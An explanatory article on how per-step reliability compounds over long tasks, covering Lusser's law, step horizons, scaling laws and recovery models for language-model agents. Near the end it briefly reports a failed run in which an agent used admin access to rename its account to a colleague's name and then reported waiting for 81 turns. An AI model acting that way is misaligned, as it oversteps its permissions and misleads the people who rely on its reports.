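# How the Reliability of Single Steps Decides Whether Long Tasks Succeed

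## What does it mean for errors to compound?

Many tasks consist of steps that build on one another, so a single mistake can spoil the whole task. When there are many steps, a chance of failure too small to notice in any one of them becomes a large chance that the whole task fails. This is what it means for errors to compound. Engineers met this problem during the Second World War, in missiles with thousands of parts. Artificial intelligence researchers have met it again with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now that people want to give them work that lasts hours or days. The arithmetic, mostly multiplication, is the same in both cases.

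Suppose someone is arranging a trip to a friend's wedding. The wedding is on 19 June, but she copies the date from the invitation as 12 June. She then books a flight, a hotel and a hire car, and asks her employer for the Friday off. She makes no further mistakes, but every booking is for the wrong week. However carefully she does the later steps, she can't fix the trip without going back to the invitation.

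A *step* is the smallest unit of work counted in an analysis. The trip here has five steps. A *chain* is a sequence of steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones. *Step reliability*, written p, is the chance of doing one step correctly, and the *error rate* is 1 − p. Someone who miscopies one date in a hundred has a step reliability of 0.99 at copying dates.

A step can be correct even when an earlier mistake has already put the task off course. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two scores to measure how long language models can carry out simple instructions without a mistake. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gets a step right starting from wherever the previous step left it, even if that was already the wrong place. Task accuracy is the share of cases with no mistake in any step so far. By these measures,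 our traveller gets four of the five steps right but fails the task.

She could also have failed because of a bad plan, such as booking a non-refundable hotel before checking that a flight would get her there in time. *Planning* means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and *execution* means carrying them out. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a program that books flights. A sensible plan is to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, then apply any discounts, then choose based on cost and travel time. A model could have that plan and still misread the baggage rules of the ninth flight. Their experiments test execution, and they think other researchers have often mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. The arithmetic of compounding is the same for planning steps and execution steps.

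Such a program is an *agent*, a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, using a tool such as a web browser and reading the result. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers on agents and long tasks, uses the word more narrowly, for only the part that picks the next action. It calls the software around that part (the loop, the tools, the memory and the routines for trying again) the harness. The survey reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so an agent's step reliability depends on both its model and its harness.

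### The product rule

The chance of getting every step right in a chain of n steps is the chance of getting the first right, times the chance of getting the second right given that the first was right, times the chance of getting the third right given that the first two were right, and so on through step n. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it is true of any chain.

Now assume that the steps are independent, meaning that knowing how one step went does not change the odds for any other. Then every "given that" drops out, and the chance of success is simply p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If all the steps are equally reliable, this becomes the *product rule*:

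chance of success = pⁿ

Of a thousand attempts at a chain of 100 steps with a step reliability of 0.99, about ten fail at the first step, which leaves 990. About ten more fail at the second, which leaves 980. The losses shrink a little as fewer attempts remain, and about 366 attempts finish all hundred steps without an error.

People sometimes guess that a 1% error rate over 100 steps makes failure certain, since 100 times 1% is 100%. What that multiplication gives is the *average number of errors* per attempt, if one imagines the attempt carrying on after a mistake. One error per attempt on average is compatible with many attempts having none, because other attempts have two or three. A short approximation brings this out. Write ε for the error rate. For small ε, the natural logarithm of 1 − ε is very nearly −ε, and so

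pⁿ = (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nε)

where e is about 2.718. The quantity nε is that same average number of errors. When it equals one, the chance of a clean run is about 1/e, or 37%, whether the chain has a hundred steps or a million. The approximation always comes out slightly too high, and the gap matters only when single steps are quite unreliable: for ten steps at 90% it gives 36.8%, against a true value of 34.9%.

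The table gives the exact chance of finishing without an error.

| Step reliability (p) | Error rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 34.9% | 0.003% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

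("Practically 0" means less than one chance in 10⁴³.) The chance of success hardly changes along the diagonals, because taking ten times as many steps at a tenth of the error rate leaves the average number of errors the same. Along a row, it falls sharply. A worker with a 1% error rate usually succeeds over ten steps, fails more often than not over a hundred, and would succeed over a thousand about once in 23,000 attempts.

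Engineers usually measure time instead of the steps used in the table. They use the *hazard rate*, which is the chance of failing at the next step, or in the next minute, given no failure so far. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) compares it to a speedometer reading. A family that drives 200 miles in four hours averages 50 miles an hour, but the speedometer reading varies during the trip, and the hazard rate corresponds to the reading at a given moment. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of lasting until time t is e^(−λt), which is the approximation above with minutes in place of steps. In a chain that obeys the product rule, the hazard rate at every step is the error rate.

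### From missile parts to steps

In engineering, the product rule is called Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) recounts that the first ten V-1 missiles reportedly all failed, exploding on the launching pad or coming down early in the English Channel, although the builders had tried hard to use good parts. The team brought in Lusser as a consultant, and he derived the law for parts "in series", meaning that the system works only if all its parts work. The reliability of such a system is the product of the reliabilities of its parts, so a machine with many excellent parts can still be unreliable. The Department of Defense partly credits Eric Pieruschka, whose version was that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ.

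By 1952 American engineers were applying the rule to their own missiles. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work 60% of the time, and that one with 300 such components would work 5% of the time. The missile with 300 components is far less reliable than any one of them, so Carhart's comparison with a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link understates the problem.

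The parts of a missile work at the same time during a flight, while the steps of a task come one after another, and a later step may take its input from an earlier one. The rule still applies to a task to the extent that the task depends on every step and the steps fail independently, because those are the only two conditions it requires.

### How big is a step?

Carhart also worked backwards from a target for the whole missile to the reliability each part would need. Military planners generally accepted that about 5% of piloted aircraft would abort a mission, so he took 5% as the target failure rate for a missile. If the missile is divided into five large components (motor, control system, guidance system, fuze, warhead), each may fail 1% of the time, but if it is divided into 50 smaller ones, each may fail only 0.1% of the time. The required reliability per component rises from 99% to 99.9%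 just because the same missile, with the same target, is divided into more parts.

Steps have no natural size either. We can divide the chain of 100 steps at 99% into ten subtasks of ten steps each. Each subtask has a 0.99¹⁰ chance of succeeding, or about 90.4%. The chance that all ten succeed is (0.99¹⁰)¹⁰, or about 36.6%, the same as before. We could also call the whole job a single step with a reliability of 36.6%. Under the product rule these descriptions are equivalent, so someone who reports "90% per step" may have built the same system as someone who reports "99% per step".

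So a reliability figure means little until one knows what unit it applies to. For Sinha and colleagues, a step is looking up the number that belongs to a given word and adding it to a running total. One *turn*, or exchange with the model, can contain one or several of these steps, so accuracy per turn and accuracy per step are different measures of the same work. Each step can itself be divided into a lookup and an addition, and the models were much more accurate at either one alone. Chen and colleagues measure a task by the number of sequential "decisions, actions, or environment interactions" it requires, and the same task could easily have a different number of each.

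Some researchers measure a task by how long it takes a person instead of by its number of steps. The philosopher Toby Ord connected the two measures in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. His model treats a task as a series of subtasks of equal length, each with the same independent chance of ending the attempt in failure. A task that takes a person twice as long then contains twice as many subtasks, so the agent's chance of success falls exponentially with length, as it does in the table. The model doesn't depend on how long a subtask is, because any choice gives the same curve.

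### Four assumptions

The product rule is a theorem, so the only way for it to go wrong is for its assumptions to fail. There are four.

1. The task needs every step. A single failure anywhere sinks the whole. Carhart contrasted missiles with piloted aircraft, which carry standby components and a copilot, so that the failure of one component need not bring the aircraft down.
2. Reliability is constant. The last step is as likely to go right as the first. (If reliabilities differ but stay fixed, one can still multiply them one by one; what goes is the short form pⁿ.) Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, came to doubt this one for agents.
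3. Steps are independent. An error in one place makes an error elsewhere neither more nor less likely. Where this is false, the "given that" clauses have to go back into the calculation.
4. There is no recovery. The first error is final, and nobody notices it and undoes it. A missile in flight is close to this ideal. A traveller who rereads the invitation a month early is not.

A case in the Department of Defense's handbook shows how much the last of these matters. If a machine fails every fifteen minutes but each repair takes a microsecond and costs little, its user will hardly mind. Yet the product rule gives the same machine a negligible chance of getting through a day.

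Papers do not always list all four assumptions. Sinha and colleagues state two: that step accuracy is independent and constant, and that the model does not correct itself, so any single error means failure. They compare these premises to ones that the AI researcher Yann LeCun used in 2023. The Department of Defense states that one component's failure is the system's failure and that components fail independently, and adds that independence is usual "for most practical purposes". That is an engineering judgement about electronic hardware, and it may not hold for a language model, whose earlier output is part of the input to every new step.

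### Two readings of one formula

People usually cite the product rule as bad news. An error rate of 1% per step, which is respectable in most human work, causes nearly two thirds of 100-step chains and almost all 1,000-step chains to fail. Carhart concluded that the many small parts of a missile must fail several orders of magnitude less often than the missile itself is allowed to. On this reading, a worker who is merely good at each step should not attempt a long task.

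Sinha and colleagues point out that small gains in step reliability also compound. Going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up in a test of single steps. Yet it raises the chance of success over 100 steps from 36.6% to 90.5%, and over 1,000 steps from one in 23,000 to more than one in three. Solving the formula for n gives the longest chain that can be completed at a given step reliability and chance of success, and that length grows very fast as p approaches one.

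Very low error rates are achievable, at least in hardware. By Carhart's account, two of the first eighteen V-2 rockets flew successfully. German engineers made about 62,000 changes during production, and the rocket reached a reliability of 75 or 80% in combat. If all of its roughly 30,000 parts had been essential and had failed independently, a 75% success rate would have meant that the average part failed about once in 100,000 flights.

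## How much longer a task does a small gain in reliability allow?

The product rule gives the chance of success for a chain of known length. To find the longest chain for a chosen chance of success, call that chance s, set pⁿ equal to s, and take the natural logarithm of both sides. That gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

This n is the *step horizon*, the number of steps a system completes without error at a stated success rate. For a small error rate ε, ln(p) is very nearly −ε. The logarithm of one half is −0.693, so at a success rate of 50%

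step horizon ≈ 0.693 / ε

A step reliability of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, 99.9% gives 693, and 99.99% gives 6,931. (The exact answer for 99% is 68.97. Sinha and colleagues round up, so their horizon is the first step at which the chance of a clean run drops below the target. Here the chance is 50.5% after 68 steps and 49.98% after 69.)

When steps are unreliable, improving them barely lengthens the horizon. Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 60% moves the horizon from 1 step to about 1.4, and a chain of two steps still fails nearly two times in three. Raising the rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 624 steps to the horizon.

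The effects differ because the first improvement removes one error in five and the second removes nine in ten. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, whatever the starting point. For example, the horizon is 3.1 steps at 80% reliability per step, 6.6 at 90% and 13.5 at 95%. Sinha and colleagues draw attention to sharp growth beyond 80%. A chart with ordinary axes does bend around there, but the bend comes from the choice of axes, since each halving of the error rate has about the same effect on either side of it.

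### In what sense is the growth exponential?

Sinha and colleagues claim in their abstract that marginal gains in step accuracy "can compound into exponential improvements" in task length. In their derivation they call the growth hyperbolic, which is accurate. The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, and its rate of change with respect to step accuracy p is about 0.693 / (1 − p)². An extra tenth of a percentage point adds 0.07 of a step at 90%, nearly 8 steps at 99%, and about 347 steps at 99.8%. Near p = 1, the horizon grows faster than any exponential function of p, because an exponential function stays finite at p = 1 while the horizon increases without limit.

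The word "exponential" does fit if we count reliability in *nines*, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each added nine divides the error rate by ten and so multiplies the horizon by about ten.

Sinha and colleagues also consider exponential growth over time. They suppose that the 50% horizon starts at one step and doubles every period, then calculate the step reliability this requires. After t periods the horizon is 2ᵗ steps, and substituting this into the formula gives a required reliability of p(t) = 2^(−1/2ᵗ).

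| Period (t) | Step reliability | Gain in percentage points | Error rate | Step horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | | 50.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 20.7 | 29.3% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 13.4 | 15.9% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 7.6 | 8.3% | 8 |
| 4 | 0.958 | 4.1 | 4.2% | 16 |
| 5 | 0.979 | 2.1 | 2.1% | 32 |

By the tenth period the horizon is 1,024 steps, but reliability has risen by only 0.07 percentage points since the ninth. Someone who looked at only the second column would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

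Exponential growth in task length is compatible with shrinking gains in accuracy but doesn't follow from them. Suppose instead that reliability goes 90%, 95%, 96.7%, 97.5%, 98%. These gains shrink too, but the error rate falls as 10%, 10%/2, 10%/3 and so on, and the horizon goes 6.6, 13.5, 20, 27, 34. It grows by about seven steps each time, which is linear growth. If reliability levelled off at 98% for good, the horizon would stay at 34. All three histories look like diminishing returns on a test of single steps, but exponential growth requires the error rate to keep halving at regular intervals, which happens only in the first.

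### The argument about diminishing returns

Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests understate improvement in how long a task an AI agent can finish. They raise the point because of a dispute about spending on *compute*, the calculation that goes into training and running models. Developers spend more and more on it, while scores on short tests rise by smaller amounts. The spending would be hard to justify by those scores alone, but employers often pay people for their time, so an agent's value may depend on the length of task it can finish.

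*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours of work and wants it to be right more often within that interval. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of error. The agent's success rate for the first engineer cannot exceed 100%, so in the long run she will notice little difference between the most expensive model and a cheaper one that benefits from the same general progress in chips and methods. The length of task that the second engineer can hand over has no such limit, and a developer who keeps outspending the others can stay ahead on it.

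Both engineers may be using the same two models. With step reliabilities of 99% and 99.9%, the models succeed on ten-step jobs 90.4% and 99.0% of the time, while their step horizons differ tenfold. Whether the longer horizon is worth paying for depends on how much time and effort it takes to interrupt the work. If a person can easily divide a thousand-step project into a hundred short jobs and check each one, a long horizon saves her little. If checking takes as long as the work, or if nobody can tell halfway through whether the work is on course, the longer horizon is close to what she gains from the better model. The diminishing-returns reply is therefore strongest for work that is hard to inspect in pieces. It also relies on the product rule, because without that rule a gain in step accuracy need not lengthen the horizon by the stated amount.

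### Strict targets

A 50% chance of success is convenient for comparing systems, but few people would accept it from a payroll program. For any target success rate s, the longest task allowed is about −ln(s) / ε steps, which shrinks quickly as s rises with ε fixed.

| Chance that the whole task succeeds | Longest chain at one error per 10,000 steps | Error rate needed for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
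| 50% | 6,931 steps | 1 in 14,400 |
| 80% | 2,231 steps | 1 in 44,800 |
| 90% | 1,054 steps | 1 in 94,900 |
| 99% | 100 steps | 1 in 995,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 steps | 1 in 10 million |

A task of 10,000 steps that must succeed 99% of the time allows about one error per million steps. Raising a task's success rate from 50% to 99% requires either a per-step error rate 69 times lower or a task 69 times shorter. This matches the 69-step horizon given above for a 99% reliable step, because a whole task that succeeds 99% of the time can serve as one step in a larger chain, and 69 such tasks in a row have an even chance of all succeeding.

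Confirming that a system meets such a target also takes a lot of work. If its true error rate were one in a million, a tester would have to watch about three million steps before the chance of seeing no errors fell to 5% (from the step-horizon formula, with s at 5%). Supporting a claim of six nines therefore requires either a test with millions of steps or an argument that doesn't rely on direct trials.

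### What does another nine cost?

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, called that work "a march of nines" in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and said that "every single nine is a constant amount of work." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and the second through fifth are still to come. Around 2014, a faultless ride in an early Waymo car made him think the technology was close. He estimated that his five years at Tesla covered "maybe three nines or two nines", but said he didn't know the exact figure. He thinks software that people depend on has the same gap between demonstration and product, because a single mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

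Karpathy meant this as a reason for patience. Under the step-horizon formula, though, a constant amount of work per nine means fast progress, because each added nine makes the feasible chain ten times longer. Gaining two or three nines in five years would double the horizon every six to nine months. This estimate relies on an engineer's recollection about cars, with no stated unit for the step, so it can't establish the rate for language models.

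Lowering the error at each step can require a much larger model. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) measures the per-step error of models that work through problems by generating a series of image frames. On its text tasks, the error fell from 17.4% for a model with 7.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) to 6.4% for one with 130 million. The error was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.36. When extended to a model with 458 million parameters, this power law predicted the error to within 2%. On a separate curve-tracing task, the exponent was −0.34, and the largest model did 8% worse than predicted.

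If error follows a power law, each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in error, multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. With an exponent of −0.36, halving the error takes about seven times as many parameters, and each additional nine takes about 600 times as many. This is much harder than adding a constant amount of work per nine, and adding nines at a steady pace requires exponentially growing resources. The 600-fold figure is an extrapolation, because the measured errors run only from 17% down to about 4%, well short of a tenfold cut.

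In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 17 billion parameters and found a similar pattern on twelve more familiar benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The negative logarithm of accuracy, −ln(p), fell as a power of training compute. The step-horizon formula divides by this same quantity, so if answering one question counts as a step, the horizon grows as a power of compute, with no approximation needed. Their formula predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of about two percentage points. That error is small for a test on which models score 70%, but too large to distinguish 99% from 99.9%, the range that determines whether long tasks succeed.

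The exponents for compute tend to be small. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times the training compute. At that rate, another nine would take about three million times the compute. They treat an answer as a string of independent tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time) and use a published law for how prediction error falls during training. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar measured exponent of about 0.12 at the low end, so halving the reducible part of the error takes some 300 times the compute. The exponent rises to about 0.38 when a problem counts as solved if any one of many attempts succeeds.

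Task lengths have grown much faster than Fogelson and colleagues' calculation would predict from compute alone. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared OpenAI's research compute with the *time horizon* of its models, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Between 2018 and 2025 the two grew at nearly the same rate, so task length doubled about once for each doubling of compute. Fogelson and colleagues' calculation would require a 90-fold increase in compute for the same gain. The comparison is loose, because a time horizon is not a step horizon and training methods also improved over the period. Still, the gap suggests that much of the gain came from those methods, or that errors on whole tasks fall faster than errors in predicting text.

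Whitfill and colleagues also looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the training method stays the same and only the compute varies. Time horizon roughly followed a power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute, levelling off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Most of these horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

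In their model, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. They apply the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, agents reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the simple trend implies. The model assumes that new methods come from experiments that use compute, so it excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research by doing it themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon trend, also predicts that compute limits will slow growth somewhat, but that work on algorithms will make up part of the loss and automated research will speed up growth later.

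### Where errors may stop falling

An error that falls as a power law need not fall to zero. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes three stages as training data increases. At first a model does no better than its best guess. Its error then falls as a power law until it reaches a floor that more data does not lower. The slope of the middle stage doesn't show where the floor is.

Ambiguous instructions are one source of a floor on the error rate. A wedding invitation that gives the date as 6/7 means 6 July to a British guest and 7 June to an American one, and reading it more carefully doesn't help. If one step in 500 depends on an instruction like this, and the worker picks the wrong meaning half the time, that adds one error per thousand steps, so the horizon can't exceed 693 steps however good the worker is. Cutting the worker's own error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000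 would ordinarily multiply the horizon by ten, but here it only raises it from 346 steps to 630. Asking the host would remove the ambiguity, but even a better reader of invitations might not think to ask.

Krajewski and colleagues looked for such ceilings in their benchmarks, some of which contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions. Their fits put the best achievable score at 90.3%, 91.2% and 94.7% on three of the twelve tests and found no ceiling below 100% on seven. They distrust the fits for the other two, where the models were still far from a perfect score. If every step of a task had a ceiling of 94.7%, the horizon could never pass 13 steps. But a wrong answer key lowers a model's score even when the model is right, so these ceilings partly reflect flaws in the tests. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* also finds a limit on single-attempt scores,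 which practically vanishes when a model gets about a hundred tries. The model must therefore have been able to answer many of the questions behind that limit, although a hundred tries would also be likely to cover either meaning of an ambiguous question.

Additional training can also shift errors from some tasks to others without reducing their number. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports on agents that operate a computer through typed commands, with eight attempts at each task. When training examples went beyond a certain length, 11 tasks improved and 13 got worse, with 18 successes gained and 19 lost overall. The number of tasks the agent solved on all eight attempts fell. Some of this is chance because there were so few attempts, but it gives reason to doubt that more of the same training will steadily add nines of reliability.

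Raising the step limit doesn't fix some failures either. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of agents on long web-browsing tasks, doubling the limit from 100 steps to 200 raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed perfectly from 44.5% to 76.5%. This is consistent with the product rule, which depends on the number of steps a task needs, because a limit that is too low cuts off runs that are going well. Even if every run that hit the new limit would eventually have succeeded, about 14% of the tasks would still have failed. In some of them, the agent gathered the information but never produced the requested document.

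## When does multiplying step reliabilities give the wrong answer?

Every horizon calculated so far relies on the product rule. The best-known use of the rule in AI is an argument by Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, that today's kind of language model is "doomed".

Researchers call these models *autoregressive* because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) pictured all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If any given token has a chance e of taking the model out of the smaller tree, he argued, an answer of n tokens is correct with chance (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. He described this on his slide as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

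Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions three of the product rule's assumptions: constant reliability, independent steps and no recovery. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether training might instead pull a model back towards the truth. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) discusses the interview.

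Whether multiplying gives the wrong answer depends partly on what counts as leaving the tree of correct answers. If it means that no correct continuation remains, recovery is impossible by definition. But suppose a model gives a wedding date as 12 June, then corrects it to 19 June. If a reader would accept the corrected answer, the mistake doesn't count as leaving the tree. A model that corrects itself therefore has a lower e, the chance of leaving the tree at each step.

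The argument doesn't need independence either, as long as e is the chance of leaving the tree at a given token when the model is still inside it. If e has the same value at every token, however small, the chance of a correct answer goes to zero as the answer grows. If e starts at 1% and halves with each token, the chance of a correct answer never falls below about 98%, even for an endless answer. So the argument depends on whether the chance of an unrecoverable error at each token stays roughly constant as the answer gets longer.

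### Uneven difficulty

Suppose an assistant takes on tasks of 20 steps each. Half the tasks are routine, and it never makes a mistake on them. The other half are hard, and its step reliability on them is 0.9. The assistant completes all the routine tasks and 12% of the hard ones, so it succeeds 56% of the time. A tester who pools the steps from both kinds finds an average reliability of 0.95, and multiplying gives a success rate of 0.95²⁰, or only 36%.

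On two-step tasks, the assistant completes every routine task and 81% of the hard ones, which averages 90.5%. Squaring its average step reliability of 95% gives 90.25%. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average, and the difference is the variance of the numbers. For longer chains, the curve pⁿ also bends upwards, so a straight line between two points on it lies above the curve. The general result is called Jensen's inequality. Whenever reliability differs from task to task, using the average reliability underestimates the success rate for any chain of two or more steps. In this example, the gap grows from a quarter of a percentage point at two steps to 20 points at twenty.

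The hazard rate also falls as these tasks go on, even though the assistant does not improve. It is 5% at the first step. By the twentieth, errors have ended most attempts at hard tasks, so nearly nine in ten of the surviving attempts are at routine ones, and the hazard rate is down to 1.2%. The average reliability of 0.95 implies a 50% horizon of 13.5 steps, but the true success rate never falls below 50% at any length.

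The 56% success rate is an average over the whole mixture of tasks, and it is wrong for each kind of task in it. A customer with a hard task still has a 12% chance of success over 20 steps.

Unevenness *within* a chain instead lowers the success rate slightly. If every task has ten perfect steps and ten steps with a reliability of 0.9, the average is again 0.95, but the chance of success is 34.9%, below the 35.8% calculated from the average. The success rate rises when the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer attempts.

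### A few decisive steps

In the sentence "the wedding is on 19 June", a mistake in the number ruins the trip, while a mistake in "the" does no harm. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, built a model of errors on this difference. They divide the n tokens of an answer into k *key tokens*, whose correctness depends on general knowledge or on distant parts of the text, and n − k others, which the nearby grammar and wording largely settle. Factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic are key tokens. Each group has its own error rate:

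chance of success ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They estimate that 5–10% of tokens are key. In one measurement they cite, about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. How well a model predicted those tokens correlated almost perfectly with its performance on tasks, while how well it predicted the rest had almost no relation to performance.

By itself, concentrating the errors in a few tokens makes an error-free answer slightly less likely. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has ten errors on average. If the errors are spread evenly, each token has an error rate of 1%, and the answer is error-free about once in 23,000 attempts. If all ten fall among 50 key tokens, each of those has an error rate of 20%, and the answer is error-free about once in 70,000 attempts.

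The model gives a more optimistic result only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer's length. The table assumes that key tokens are wrong 1% of the time, that other tokens are never wrong, and that a 1,000-token answer contains 50 key tokens.

| How the number of key tokens grows | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 60.5% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
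| With the square root of length | 60.5% | 20.4% | 0.7% |
| With the logarithm of length | 60.5% | 51% | 43% |
| Not at all | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.5% |

Arbuzov and colleagues think one of the lower three rows is right, because even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of critical decisions. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on the same benchmark. Some of their evidence fits the top row better. If the share of key tokens is a stable 9%, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and success still falls exponentially, though more slowly than if every token were risky.

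They also cite a method that discards 99% of a model's stored context while losing less than 1.5% in accuracy, which they think would be impossible unless the number of key tokens were bounded. But that result concerns how much a model needs to look back at, and doesn't give the number of decisive choices in what it has yet to write.

Whether a longer task has more decisive points probably depends on the task. An essay that defends one thesis may have the same few decisive points at fifty pages as at five. A payroll run has at least one decisive figure for every employee, so ten times as many employees means ten times as many chances to pay someone the wrong amount.

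### Recovery

The traveller who booked the wrong week might have reread the invitation in time to change her bookings. A model with three states can represent this. An attempt is *clean* while it contains no uncorrected error, *contaminated* when it contains an error that someone could still fix, and *failed* when the damage is final. At each step, a clean attempt becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated attempt fails with probability b, becomes clean again with probability r, and otherwise stays contaminated. With q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.45, the probabilities are as follows.

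| State now | Clean after the next step | Contaminated after the next step | Failed after the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| Contaminated | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Let x be the chance that a contaminated attempt fails before anyone fixes it. Either it fails at the next step, with chance b, or it stays contaminated, with chance 1 − b − r, and faces the same odds again. So x = b + (1 − b − r)x, which gives

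x = b / (b + r)

Here that is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%. Only one error in ten proves fatal, so the effective failure rate is about 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.003 per step. (The exact long-run rate is 0.0028, because an attempt that is already contaminated spends some steps waiting for a fix or a failure.)

With an error rate of 3% per step and no recovery, 4.8% of attempts would be free of errors after 100 steps. With recovery, about 71% finish free of errors, 4% finish with an error still in the work, and the rest fail. Recovery also raises the number of steps at which half of the attempts have failed from 23 to about 245.

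The share of fatal errors depends on the ratio of r to b. Doubling the recovery rate r to 0.9 cuts that share from 10% to 5.3%, and so does halving b to 0.025. Our traveller could raise r by rereading the invitation more often, and lower b by booking hotels with free cancellation.

As long as b is above zero, success still falls exponentially with length, at the lower rate. Miranda proposes a simpler alternative with two states, on course and off course, and no final failure. This corresponds to b = 0. With the same q and r, the chance of being clean settles at 0.45 / 0.48, about 94%, however long the task. Miranda suggests comparing such a curve with LeCun's on systems that include a strict checker, such as Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that rejects invalid steps so the language model can back up and try again. If the curve with recovery fits better, the useful comparison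 is between autoregressive models with and without a checker. Miranda describes the test but gives no results.

Using an average recovery rate can also make a task look more reliable than it is. Suppose that nine in ten errors have a recovery rate of 0.45 and the tenth is never noticed. The average recovery rate is then 0.405, for which the formula gives an 11% chance that an error is fatal. The true figure is 19%, because every unnoticed error ends in failure if the task goes on long enough.

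Uncorrected errors are common in failed runs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

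In one reported run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

We can't calculate the recovery rate from these figures, because the researchers chose only failed runs, which excludes any run in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the job. They also had a language model do the annotation. The study does show that to recover, an agent must both have the evidence and connect it with its mistake. Going over its own reasoning again may not be enough to make that connection. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without information from outside the model.

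### Errors that breed errors

An error can also make later errors more likely. The classic analysis comes from *imitation learning*, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's demonstrations. A program that learns to steer from a careful driver gets many examples of keeping to the middle of the road but few of getting back to it. If it drifts towards the verge, it enters a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, so it is more likely to steer badly again.

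Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitation learner's losses can grow with the square of the task's length. In the version that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a learner that chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of acting on its own.

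Suppose ε is one in a thousand and the learner gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over 100 steps it makes 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't spread. Over 200 steps it makes 18.8, nearly four times as many as over 100, because doubling the length doubles both the number of chances to make the first mistake and the average number of steps left after it.

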